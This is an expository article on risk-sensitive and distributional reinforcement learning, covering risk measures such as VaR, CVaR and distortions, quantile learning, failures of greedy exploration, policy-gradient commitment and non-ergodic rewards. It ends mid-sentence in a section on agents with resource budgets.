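# Risk-sensitive exploration in reinforcement learning, and why maximum-reward policies can miss the best behaviour

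## Returns, exploration and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Most standard methods choose the action with the highest estimated average total reward. Risk-sensitive methods also consider how good or bad the possible outcomes are and how likely each one is. Accounting for risk changes what a trained program does when an action usually brings a high reward but occasionally leads to disaster. It also changes which actions the program tries while learning, and therefore what it can learn.

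The agent is the program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent chooses an action at each step based on the current state, and the environment responds with a reward and the next state. For a simulated car, the state might be a camera image and the speed, the action a steering angle, and the reward a small positive number for every metre of road. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

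The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given moment on. Most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

Z = R₀ + gamma R₁ + gamma² R₂ + …

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and gamma is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many agents estimate it with a separate learned part, the critic.

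The simplest way to use these estimates is the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate. A maximum-reward policy always follows this rule. Its name can mislead, because it chooses the action with the highest estimated average return, which may not be the action that could bring the largest single reward.

An agent that learns by acting has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that currently look worse to find out whether they are. It sees a reward only for the action it takes, so if it always acted greedily, choosing the action with the highest estimated value, it might never correct an estimate that was too low for another action. The usual minimal method is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks uniformly at random among all actions with a small probability epsilon and acts greedily otherwise. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes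 the lower-ranked action on average one step in twenty. Training runs often start with a large epsilon and shrink it as the estimates improve. The random picks ignore what the agent has learned, so they are as likely to select an action that has always ended badly as a promising one.

### The return distribution

Suppose an agent faces one decision with two actions. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The safe action always returns 4. The risky action's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so a maximum-reward policy always takes it.

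An action's average return leaves out most of what one would want to know when choosing between actions. Its return distribution includes all the returns the action may lead to, with their probabilities. Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn this distribution for each action instead of only the average.

Quantiles can describe a distribution of returns. The quantile at level q, written z(q), is the smallest return such that the agent gets that much or less with probability at least q. For the risky action, z(q) is −40 at every level up to 0.1 and 10 at every level above it. For the safe action, it is 4 at every level. Averaging z(q) evenly over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the ordinary average return.

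An agent can be unsure of a return for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. More experience removes only the epistemic kind. The risky action will keep returning −40 one time in ten however often the agent takes it. After three tries of that action, there is a 73 per cent chance that the agent has seen only 10s and has no evidence of the −40.

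The return distribution describes only aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it captures the randomness of the agent's interaction with the environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise distinguishes the distribution of returns from a distribution over what the average return might be, given limited data. The two distributions can look alike on a graph, but they call for different behaviour during exploration.

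### From a distribution to one number

The agent still needs one number per action to rank its choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how distributional learning supplies the distribution and a risk measure converts it into a single objective that encodes an attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent judges actions by their average return. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and a risk-seeking agent to good ones.

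Value at risk (VaR) is simply a low quantile:

VaR at level q = z(q)

The risky action's VaR is −40 at the one-tenth level and 10 at the one-fifth level, which is better than the safe action's 4. The VaR at one fifth would still be 10 if the disaster's return were −4,000 instead of −40, because VaR depends on where the bad tail begins, not on how low the returns in it are.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the tail. It is the average of the worst given fraction of returns:

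CVaR of the worst fraction q = the average of z(u) over all levels u from 0 to q

The worst tenth of the risky action's returns are all −40, so its CVaR at that level is −40. The worst fifth is half −40s and half 10s, which gives a CVaR of −15. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, and Théate and Ernst (2022) use this definition in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ greatly for discrete ones. In the example, the VaR at one fifth is 10 and every return is at or below 10, so the shortcut gives 5, which is the average of all returns and doesn't reflect the tail risk.

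The direction of the CVaR parameter also differs between papers. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) uses a parameter of 0.1 for the worst tenth of returns. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 0.9 for the worst tenth, because it measures costs, where larger numbers are worse, and averages the costs above that quantile.

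Exponential utility takes another route and bends the returns themselves before averaging:

(1/beta) log E[exp(beta Z)]

where E stands for the average. A negative beta makes the measure risk-averse and a positive beta makes it risk-seeking. As beta goes to minus infinity the value approaches the worst possible return, near zero it approaches the average, and towards plus infinity it approaches the best. For the risky action at beta = −0.1, the average of exp(−0.1 Z) is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 54.6, or about 5.79. Its logarithm is 1.756, and dividing by −0.1 gives about −17.6. At beta = +0.1 the same action is worth about 9.0.

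For small beta, the measure is close to the average plus beta/2 times the variance. (*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) prints this expansion without the one half.) The approximation soon becomes inaccurate as beta moves away from zero. The risky action has a variance of 225, so at beta = −0.1 the approximation gives −6.25, while the true value is −17.6. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the ranking of actions as multiplying beta by ten. A beta that suits one task may therefore be far too cautious in another, a problem that CVaR does not have.

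Distortion risk measures leave the returns alone and reweight the quantiles. Take a function g that maps levels between 0 and 1 to levels between 0 and 1, and compute

the average of z(g(u)), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If g(u) = u, this is the ordinary average. If g lowers the levels, low quantiles come up more often and the measure is risk-averse. CVaR belongs to this family, with g(u) = 0.1u for the worst tenth of outcomes. Dabney and colleagues also use a function by the actuary Shaun Wang, which converts the level to a position on the standard normal curve, shifts it by a constant and converts it back. With a shift of −0.75, it values the risky action at about −4.9. Unlike CVaR, it always gives the good outcomes some weight. Their power function, with its parameter at −2, equals the average of the worst of three independent draws. Three draws of the risky action include at least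 one −40 with probability 1 − 0.9³, about 27 per cent, so the value is −3.55.

Shen and colleagues offer a way to compare such measures when an action has only two outcomes. They find the probability that would make the ordinary average equal to each measure's value. The third column of the table gives this probability for the −40 outcome, whose true probability is 10 per cent. The safe action scores 4 on every measure.

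| Measure | Value of the risky action | Implied chance of −40 | Higher-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5 | 10% | Risky |
| VaR at one tenth | −40 | 100% | Safe |
| VaR at one fifth | 10 | 0% | Risky |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −40 | 100% | Safe |
| CVaR, worst fifth | −15 | 50% | Safe |
| Exponential utility, beta = −0.1 | −17.6 | 55% | Safe |
| Exponential utility, beta = +0.1 | 9.0 | 2% | Risky |
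| Wang distortion, shift −0.75 | −4.9 | 30% | Safe |
| Power distortion, parameter −2 | −3.55 | 27% | Safe |

The safe action ranks first once the implied chance passes 12 per cent, so slight risk aversion is enough in this example. An exponential utility with beta just below −0.008 puts the safe action first, and so does the CVaR of any fraction smaller than five sixths. Stronger risk aversion increases how much reward the agent would give up for safety. At beta = −0.1, it would accept a certain loss of 17 rather than take the risky action. That is hard to defend when the risky action gains 5 on average, unless the outcome scored as −40 is really much worse than a loss of 40.

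Bending returns and reweighting quantiles rest on different theories of choice. Bending returns rests on expected utility theory, which includes an axiom of independence: if X is better than Y, then a lottery between X and some third prospect is better than the same lottery between Y and that prospect. People regularly violate this axiom. As Dabney and colleagues recount, the economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1987 that replacing it with an axiom about mixing outcome values instead of probabilities leads to distortion measures, which reweight quantiles. Neither theory determines which level of risk is right for a given task. When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, some of these measures also require it to remember the reward it has already collected.

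### How an agent learns quantiles

The agent never sees a return distribution. It sees one return at a time, or part of one, and has to build the quantiles from those samples. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, borrowed a method for this from statistics and economics. For the quantile at level q, the loss on each sample is

- q × (sample − estimate), if the sample lies above the estimate
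- (1 − q) × (estimate − sample), if it lies below

(The paper's prose swaps the two weights, but its formula gives them as here.) A simple update reduces this loss. Each sample above the estimate raises it by a small step times q, and each sample below lowers it by the same step times 1 − q. The two movements balance when a fraction q of the samples falls below the estimate, which makes the estimate the quantile at level q.

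Suppose an agent keeps ten estimates for the risky action, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, all starting at 0. The lowest rises by 0.05 of a step on nine samples in ten and falls by 0.95 of a step on the tenth, so on average it sinks until it reaches −40. The next rises by 0.15 and falls by 0.85 on the same samples, so on average it climbs to 10, as do the other eight. The agent ends up with one estimate of −40 and nine of 10. It correctly calculates the overall average as 5 and the average of the lowest two as −15.

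With only four estimates, at levels 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, all of them rise to 10. The critic's estimates then don't reflect the disaster at all, and even their average is wrong. An agent meant to avoid rare disasters needs estimates at levels below the disaster's probability, and enough data to include one. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles per action in their main experiments.

In a task with many steps, the agent updates its estimates before it has seen the full return. It adds the reward it has just received to gamma times a quantile estimate for the next state and action, and treats the sum as a sample of the return. This works for a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues proved that each full round of exact updates shrinks the distance to the true distribution by at least the factor gamma, and the 2017 quantile paper extended the result to a limited set of quantiles.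 The guarantee weakens when the agent keeps changing its policy to the greedy one. In a counterexample from Bellemare and colleagues, one action returns 0 for certain and the other returns slightly more than 1 or slightly more than −1, with equal probability. Their averages are almost equal, so a tiny error can switch the greedy choice. The switch barely changes the average return estimated for the preceding state, but it changes the estimated distribution from two outcomes near 1 and −1 to a certain 0. An agent that ranks actions by their tails relies on the part of the estimate that is slower to settle.

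The method has worked well in practice. Dabney and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with wind and random slips, where they could measure the true distribution by running a fixed policy a thousand times. After training, 32 learned quantiles came close to it. In 2017 results on 57 Atari games, their agent reached a median best score of 211 per cent of a human baseline, against 178 per cent for an earlier distributional agent and 79 per cent for DQN, the standard network that learns only averages. All three agents still chose their actions by the average, so the gain came from learning the distribution and did not involve risk. Risk-sensitive methods have kept the same technique, usually with a loss smoothed near zero. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) still trains its critic this way.

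The implicit quantile network of 2018 removed the fixed list of levels. It takes the level q as an input, alongside the state, and outputs the matching quantile for each action. This makes risk measures easy to apply. To estimate the CVaR of the worst tenth of returns, the agent draws levels between 0 and 0.1, instead of between 0 and 1, and averages the resulting quantiles. Dabney and colleagues found that 32 draws per decision were enough.

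### Three places where a level of risk can enter

A level of risk is a setting that determines how much weight an agent gives to bad and good outcomes when it compares actions. There are three such settings, each with a different effect, although papers often call an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking as though there were only one.

While gathering data, the agent follows epsilon-greedy but replaces the greedy choice with one based on its level of risk. That level determines which parts of the environment the agent visits, and so what data it has for its estimates. In the example, a strongly risk-averse agent would take the risky action only on its random steps and would learn about it slowly.

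Each update target assumes a choice of action in the next state, and the level of risk used to make that choice changes what the critic learns about every earlier state. For a state that leads to the example's decision, the critic learns a one-in-ten chance of −40 if the agent chooses the action with the highest average return, but a guaranteed return of 4 if it chooses by the CVaR of the worst tenth.

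An agent that has stored quantiles of each action's return can rank its actions by a different risk measure without retraining. However, those quantiles describe the returns the agent would get if it kept behaving as the training target assumed. If it applies a more cautious measure at every later step, it will behave differently, and the quantiles will no longer describe its returns exactly.

Théate and Ernst use the same measure in all three places, giving equal weight to the average return and the VaR at one tenth. One of their test tasks is a grid of nine squares with two goals at equal distance. The first gives an average reward of 0.3 with little variation, while the second gives about 1 three times in four and about −1 otherwise. Including step penalties, DQN had an average return of 0.3 and a VaR of −1.25, while the risk-sensitive agent had an average of 0.1 and a VaR of −0.13. The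 risk-sensitive agent greatly reduced risk for a modest loss in average return, but the task was built to offer this trade. Because the measure was used in all three places, the results don't identify which one produced the change.

The same difficulty affects an experiment by Dabney and colleagues, who used one risk setting for both the training target and the choice of actions, so better exploration cannot be separated from a better objective in their results. They scored the agents by average return on six Atari games. They expected a risk-seeking setting to improve exploration, but it did significantly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the games. Both risk-averse settings they tried did much better than risk-neutral on *Asterix* and *Assault*, although the more cautious one, the CVaR of the worst tenth of returns, did somewhat worse on two others. They do not establish why,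 but suggest that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which in many games also increases the score.

An agent can treat risk differently in its objective and in its exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* combines a cautious objective based on CVaR, which averages the worst costs, with optimistic exploration, in which the agent values an uncertain action at the high end of what it might be worth.

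## How an agent that always picks the highest estimate can miss the best policy

An agent can miss the policy with the highest average return even when that return is exactly what its designers want. As the previous section explained, a greedy agent may never correct an estimate that is too low, because it stops taking that action. Estimates that are too high tend to correct themselves, because the agent keeps taking the action and finds that the return is lower than expected. Learning this way can be very harmful if the critic has underestimated a rare crash. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that neglecting an underrated action can sacrifice a lot of reward, because the action could be the best one and would then bring a benefit on every later visit.

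### Two actions and an unlucky start

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, in which the agent faces the same decision again and again. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. The agent tries B once, and from then on takes whichever action has the higher sample average, choosing B if they are equal.

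B's sample average drops below 0.5 as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. The agent then switches to A permanently, because A keeps returning 0.5 and B's average can't change unless the agent takes B.

The probability of this follows from the gambler's ruin problem, which asks how likely a gambler is to go broke over a long series of bets. Let x be the probability that failures ever get one ahead, starting from equal counts. The first try fails with probability 0.4, which settles the matter. It succeeds with probability 0.6, and then failures have to gain one twice over, with probability x each time:

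x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.4/0.6 (two thirds). The answer is two thirds because successes are more common than failures, so their lead may grow so large that failures never catch up.

In two runs out of three, then, the agent ends up taking the worse action for ever, and earns 0.1 less per step on average than it would with B. When it drops B, it usually does so early, after the first try in 40 per cent of all runs and after the third in about another 10 per cent. If B paid out only 40 per cent of the time, A would be better, and the same rule would correctly drop B in every run.

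Regret is the return lost during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Here it grows linearly with the number of steps, by an average of about 0.067 per step over all runs. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) proves the same linear growth for two actions that each give a random reward of 0 or 1. The regret of good bandit algorithms grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

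### More data, more foresight and more structure

Trying B more often at the start helps less than one might expect. An agent that takes B ten times before it begins to compare still abandons it in 41 per cent of runs, and one that takes it a hundred times does so in about 3.5 per cent. A slightly poor start is enough to make the agent abandon B. Ten failures in a row happen only about once in ten thousand runs, which is far too rare to explain the 41 per cent.

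Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved a general version of this for two actions with 0-or-1 rewards. If the agent starts with N samples of each action, and the average rewards differ by a gap D and are not too close to 0 or 1, the probability that it never takes the better action again is at least proportional to

(1/√N) × exp(−c N D²)

where c is a constant. When the gap is small compared with 1/√N, the second factor hardly matters, and it takes four times as many samples to halve this minimum. Earlier proofs relied on every initial sample of the better action being a failure, which becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows.

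Banihashem and colleagues also studied pessimistic agents, which value each action at the low end of the plausible range for its average reward, and found the same minimum failure probability under similar conditions. A fixed amount of optimism makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An agent that plans a few steps ahead for its own benefit can still explore too little. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a sequence of agents that each make a fixed number of decisions. Every agent sees all earlier results and picks the best plan for its own short episode. The agents do explore within their episodes, but in every instance of the model there is some probability that they collectively give up on the better action. This holds whether an agent cares about the sum of its rewards, the best one or the worst one, so changing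 its attitude to risk within the episode doesn't remove the problem. The proof assumes two actions with random 0-or-1 rewards and a small penalty for each try. If rewards were fixed and agents cared only about their best one, the first agent could solve the problem by trying both actions.

Whether greedy choice fails also depends on what the agent can learn about one action by taking another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for failure when the agent knows that one of a finite set of reward models is true. Greedy choice fails if the set contains a decoy, which is a false model whose best action is actually inferior but has exactly the average reward the model predicts. In the example, a model in which A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.3 is a decoy. A also averages 0.5 in reality, so the agent can take A for ever without discovering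 that the model is false. If the agent knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, it could work out B's 0.6 from A's 0.5, and there would be no decoy.

Where greedy choice succeeds under this condition, the problem is easy enough that any reasonable algorithm would succeed too. Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning over many steps. For the cases where greedy choice fails, they guarantee only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, and it may be very small.

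Greedy choice can still do well when the situation changes a lot from step to step and rewards depend on it linearly, because the changes make the agent try different actions. It can also do well with a very large number of actions, as *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found, because an agent that wrongly drops one good action usually has another nearly as good. The same paper notes that greedy choice can miss the best action, and that even a 1 per cent chance of this makes the regret linear.

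Epsilon-greedy choice fixes the problem in the two-action example. With an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes B on at least one step in twenty, so its estimate of B eventually approaches 0.6. After that, it still takes A on one step in twenty, which lowers the average reward per step by 0.005. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a schedule that shrinks epsilon over time, to about 3 per cent by the millionth step with two actions. The regret after t steps then grows roughly as t to the power 2/3, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

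### When the reward comes at the end of a chain

Random picks work much less well when a reward depends on a long series of correct choices. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices in a row and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes (runs through the task). The other episodes bring no reward, so the agent can't learn from them which of its choices were right.

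Osband and colleagues turned this into a standard test, now often called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid with N rows. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right, and the action that moves it right can differ from cell to cell. A chest in the bottom-right corner is equally likely to hold a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The agent opens the chest only if it moves right all N times, and each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N.

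With 20 rows, the best possible learner finds out what is in the chest after 10.5 episodes on average. It moves right wherever it knows how to, and guesses elsewhere. An agent that picks at random needs about a million episodes, and each extra row doubles the number. At 50 rows it is about 1.1 quadrillion. (The paper's text puts it at over a quintillion, which is too high.)

A purely greedy agent never opens the chest, even if it plans perfectly with what it knows. The chest is equally likely to hold a treasure or a bomb, so it is worth 0 on average, and getting there takes 0.01 off the reward. Staying away is therefore the right decision for the next episode alone. But if the chest holds a treasure, the agent could collect 0.99 in every later episode, so one visit adds about 0.5 to the expected reward of each later episode.

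Exploring only when an action gives immediate information is also not enough. Once the agent knows which action means "right" in the first cell, taking it again reduces its reward and gives no new information immediately. The useful information is 19 moves further on. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for methods that take such later opportunities into account.

Epsilon-greedy choice can be worse than picking at random here. Once the agent has learned that moving right is penalized, its greedy choice is to move left. With an epsilon of 0.1, it moves right with a probability of 0.05 in each cell, so it gets past ten such cells about once in ten trillion episodes.

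*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) tried a simple improvement to epsilon-greedy, in which the agent repeats a random action for several steps. This helps when the same action is correct many times in a row, but after an adversarial change to DeepSea, its performance fell to that of ordinary epsilon-greedy. Methods that direct exploration towards what the agent doesn't know can do far better. One such method, in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), reached the goal at depth 250 within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. Picking actions at random would take about 10⁷⁵ episodes.

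DeepSea is an artificial task designed so that random exploration does poorly. Epsilon-greedy agents can learn well in the many tasks that give some reward along the way. DeepSea still shows that the number of random actions matters less than whether the agent can take the right ones in sequence.

### Policies that commit too early

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly to raise the average reward. They are the standard reinforcement learning methods for training language models to reason. Some exploration happens automatically because the agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities, but early successes with some actions make it try the others less often.

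Such a policy usually gives each action a a parameter θ(a) and makes its probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)), a rule known as softmax. In a bandit, the gradient of the average reward with respect to θ(a) is

π(a) × (average reward of a − average reward of the whole policy)

If the policy rarely takes an action, π(a) is small and so is the gradient, however good the action is. In the two-action example, the gradient for B is 0.025 when both actions have a probability of 50 per cent, and about 0.001 when A has a probability of 99 per cent.

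The agent normally has to estimate the gradient from the action it has just taken. With positive rewards and no correction, every sampled action becomes more likely, including the worse one. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared several update rules in this setting. For the action just taken, two of them raise θ(a) by

- learning rate × (1 − π(a)) × reward, in the plain softmax policy gradient
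- learning rate × reward / π(a), in the natural policy gradient

Unlike plain policy gradient updates, natural policy gradient updates don't shrink as an action's probability approaches 1. This makes the natural method much faster when it has exact gradients, but when it learns from sampled actions, the same speed can make the agent commit permanently to a suboptimal action.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example starts with equal probabilities and a learning rate of 1. Under the natural gradient, it has a 24 per cent chance of taking A on all of the first ten steps. A is then so likely that the agent will probably never try B, so the chance that it takes A for ever is also about 24 per cent. Under the plain gradient, the chance that it takes A on all of the first ten steps is 7 per cent, and the chance that it takes A for ever is zero.

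Mei and colleagues measure this tendency by the committal rate, which is how fast the total probability of all other actions would fall if the agent sampled one action forever. Under the plain gradient, that probability falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent eventually samples another action. Under the natural gradient, the probability falls exponentially and the corresponding sum is finite, so there is a nonzero chance that the agent never samples another action again. They prove that a method can guarantee the best policy only if it commits to inferior actions no faster than 1/t.

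For a broad class of methods without outside information, this means that a method can be certain to reach the best policy eventually only if it converges no faster than 1/t. Faster methods have some chance of settling on the wrong policy. Mei and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the same algorithm can give very different results with different random seeds, since popular methods such as PPO build on the natural gradient. They also show that running a fast method enough times and keeping the best result can make the chance of failure as small as desired. If each of ten independent runs had a two-in-three chance of failing, like the greedy agent above, the chance of all ten failing would be less than 2 per cent.

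Subtracting a baseline from the reward also changes how quickly a policy commits to one action. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that with a low baseline, natural gradient updates quickly push the policy towards one action, possibly a poor one, while a high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it has just taken. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that using the policy's own average reward as the baseline can ensure that natural gradient updates reach the best policy. With this baseline, if the agent takes action A nearly every time, A's reward almost equals the baseline, so taking A again hardly changes the policy.

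Mei and colleagues assumed rewards without noise. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, in a bandit with noisy rewards, the plain softmax gradient converges to the best action at any constant learning rate if no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this, under certain conditions, to policies that compute their action preferences from features.

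These guarantees hold only in the limit, and convergence can take a very long time. *Small steps no more* also reports simulations with four actions, using ten runs of a million steps for each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly settled on the best action. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. Those rates are extreme, but if training stops at a million steps, a policy that would have recovered after ten million is no better in practice than one that would never recover. The proof also covers only bandits, not chains of decisions.

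Researchers call a similar problem in language models entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next words, and it falls as the policy concentrates on fewer words. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how early collapse often leads to a local optimum. The model becomes more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recorded one training run of a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring.

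A policy that has found the best behaviour should commit to it, so falling entropy alone isn't evidence of failure. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving. It then returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. The paper notes that when a task has many steps, a small loss of variety at each step can greatly reduce the variety of whole attempts. The test for collapse can still miss an agent whose reward is improving slowly towards a mediocre policy.

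### A failed search or a wrong goal

The failures above come from acting on estimates based on limited data, not from maximising reward in itself. If the agent knows the true average return of each action when followed by optimal behaviour, always choosing the action with the highest return gives the best possible average. An agent with a correct model of the environment can compute these returns without exploring.

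Exploration is also worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learns. Without later tries, the agent should take the action it currently believes is best. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use this point as the basis for an objective that rewards the best of several tries.

Suppose the agent in the two-action example initially considers every success rate for B equally likely, and its first try of B fails. B's expected reward is now one third, so trying it again lowers the expected reward for that step by one sixth compared with taking A. Even if the second try revealed B's exact success rate, knowing it would add only 1/24 to the expected reward of each later step, because B is probably worse than A. The agent therefore gains nothing overall from the second try if four or fewer steps remain after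 it, but if thousands remain, giving up on B after one failure is a mistake.

One can tell a failed search from a wrong goal by asking what the agent would do if its estimates were exact. Given the true averages of 0.5 and 0.6, the greedy agent takes B at once and the loss disappears. But in the earlier choice between a guaranteed 4 and a gamble that usually returns 10 but sometimes −40, a maximum-reward policy that knows the exact averages of 4 and 5 still takes the gamble, and still gets −40 one time in ten. If that is unacceptable, better exploration won't help, because the agent has already found the policy with the highest average return.

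## When the highest average return is the wrong goal

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so maximizing average return favours it, but a designer might well prefer the sure 5. Similarly, most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million or nothing, because $2 million is less than twice as good to them as $900,000.

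Expected utility theory models this preference by applying a function that flattens out as returns grow. With the square root, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of 3.32, or 1.66. For a single decision, a designer can build this into the reward by giving the agent 2.24 instead of 5 and 3.32 instead of 11. Transforming each reward this way doesn't work when the agent collects rewards over many steps.

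### What a reward for each step can't express

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 5 twice, and its utility is the square root of the total. The first 5 adds 2.24 to its utility and the second adds only 0.93. A Markovian reward depends only on the current step, so it must be the same both times if the agent takes the same action in the same state.

The best choice also depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose its last decision is between the sure 5 and the gamble. Under the square root, the sure 5 is better if the agent has collected less than about 10.1, and the gamble is better if it has collected more. A policy that sees only the current state can't follow this rule.

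Skalse and Abate consider two Markovian rewards that rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order. They prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return under one reward equals the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Rescaling and shifting returns in this way doesn't change an agent's attitude to risk, so no Markovian reward can produce returns equal to the square root, the logarithm or an exponential utility of the original returns.

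The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. If an environment branches like a tree, with only one route to each state, the state determines what the agent has earned so far, and a designer can build any utility into the reward. But the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

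The theorem also concerns how a reward ranks all policies, not only which one it ranks first. For any fixed rule from states to actions, some Markovian reward makes that rule optimal. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

### Bets that multiply wealth

Average and typical results can differ greatly when gains and losses multiply. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a coin toss that multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is 1.05 per round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95.

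An agent that starts with 100 and stakes everything each time can expect the following:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.014% |

The average is high because a tiny share of runs get exceptionally many heads. Researchers call a reward process non-ergodic when the average over many agents differs from one agent's average over a long run.

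Baumann and colleagues let an agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round. They trained it with the policy-gradient method PPO for 100,000 episodes, then tested it in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. The agent started each run with a wealth of 100, and its final wealth had a median of 0.00025 and a mean of 115. When they instead rewarded the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883.

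When Baumann and colleagues tested the first agent a million times, its mean return was about 48,000. Its policy's high average came from runs so rare that 100 tests were unlikely to include any, so in 100 tests the agent appeared to do worse even on the average it was trained to maximise.

The best stake for long-run growth follows from multiplying the two possible factors. If the agent stakes a fraction F, a head and a tail together multiply its wealth by

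(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

Typical growth is highest, at about 0.6 per cent per round, when the agent stakes a quarter of its wealth (F = 0.25). Staking more than half makes wealth shrink in the long run, even though average wealth is highest when the agent stakes everything. Staking a quarter for 1,000 rounds would turn 100 into a median of about 50,000, so the agent trained on logarithms probably hadn't found the best stake. In some training runs, the agent got stuck at staking nothing.

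The logarithm suits this game because gains and losses multiply wealth. When the dynamics are unknown, Baumann and colleagues try to learn a suitable transformation from data. *Beyond expected value* (2025) avoids that step by estimating the long-run growth rate directly from observed rewards and adding it to the usual objective.

The case against maximising average wealth depends on whether bets can be pooled. An investor who spreads money over many independent coins in each round, and pools the results before the next, would earn close to 5 per cent per round. An agent that can't pool its bets gets only the result of its own sequence of tosses.

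Avoiding eventual ruin doesn't always require a new objective. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one earns 80, but a robot that always goes direct will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

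Here the average return gives the right answer if it includes the deliveries that a destroyed robot can't make. The safe route has the higher average total over 23 or more trips, so the mistake is to judge each trip separately. In the coin toss, looking further ahead doesn't help, because staking everything maximises average wealth over any number of rounds.

### Agents that must survive to continue

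Having to survive can make an agent cautious or reckless even if its objective is an ordinary average. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. It can't lose more than it has, so the value of an action is

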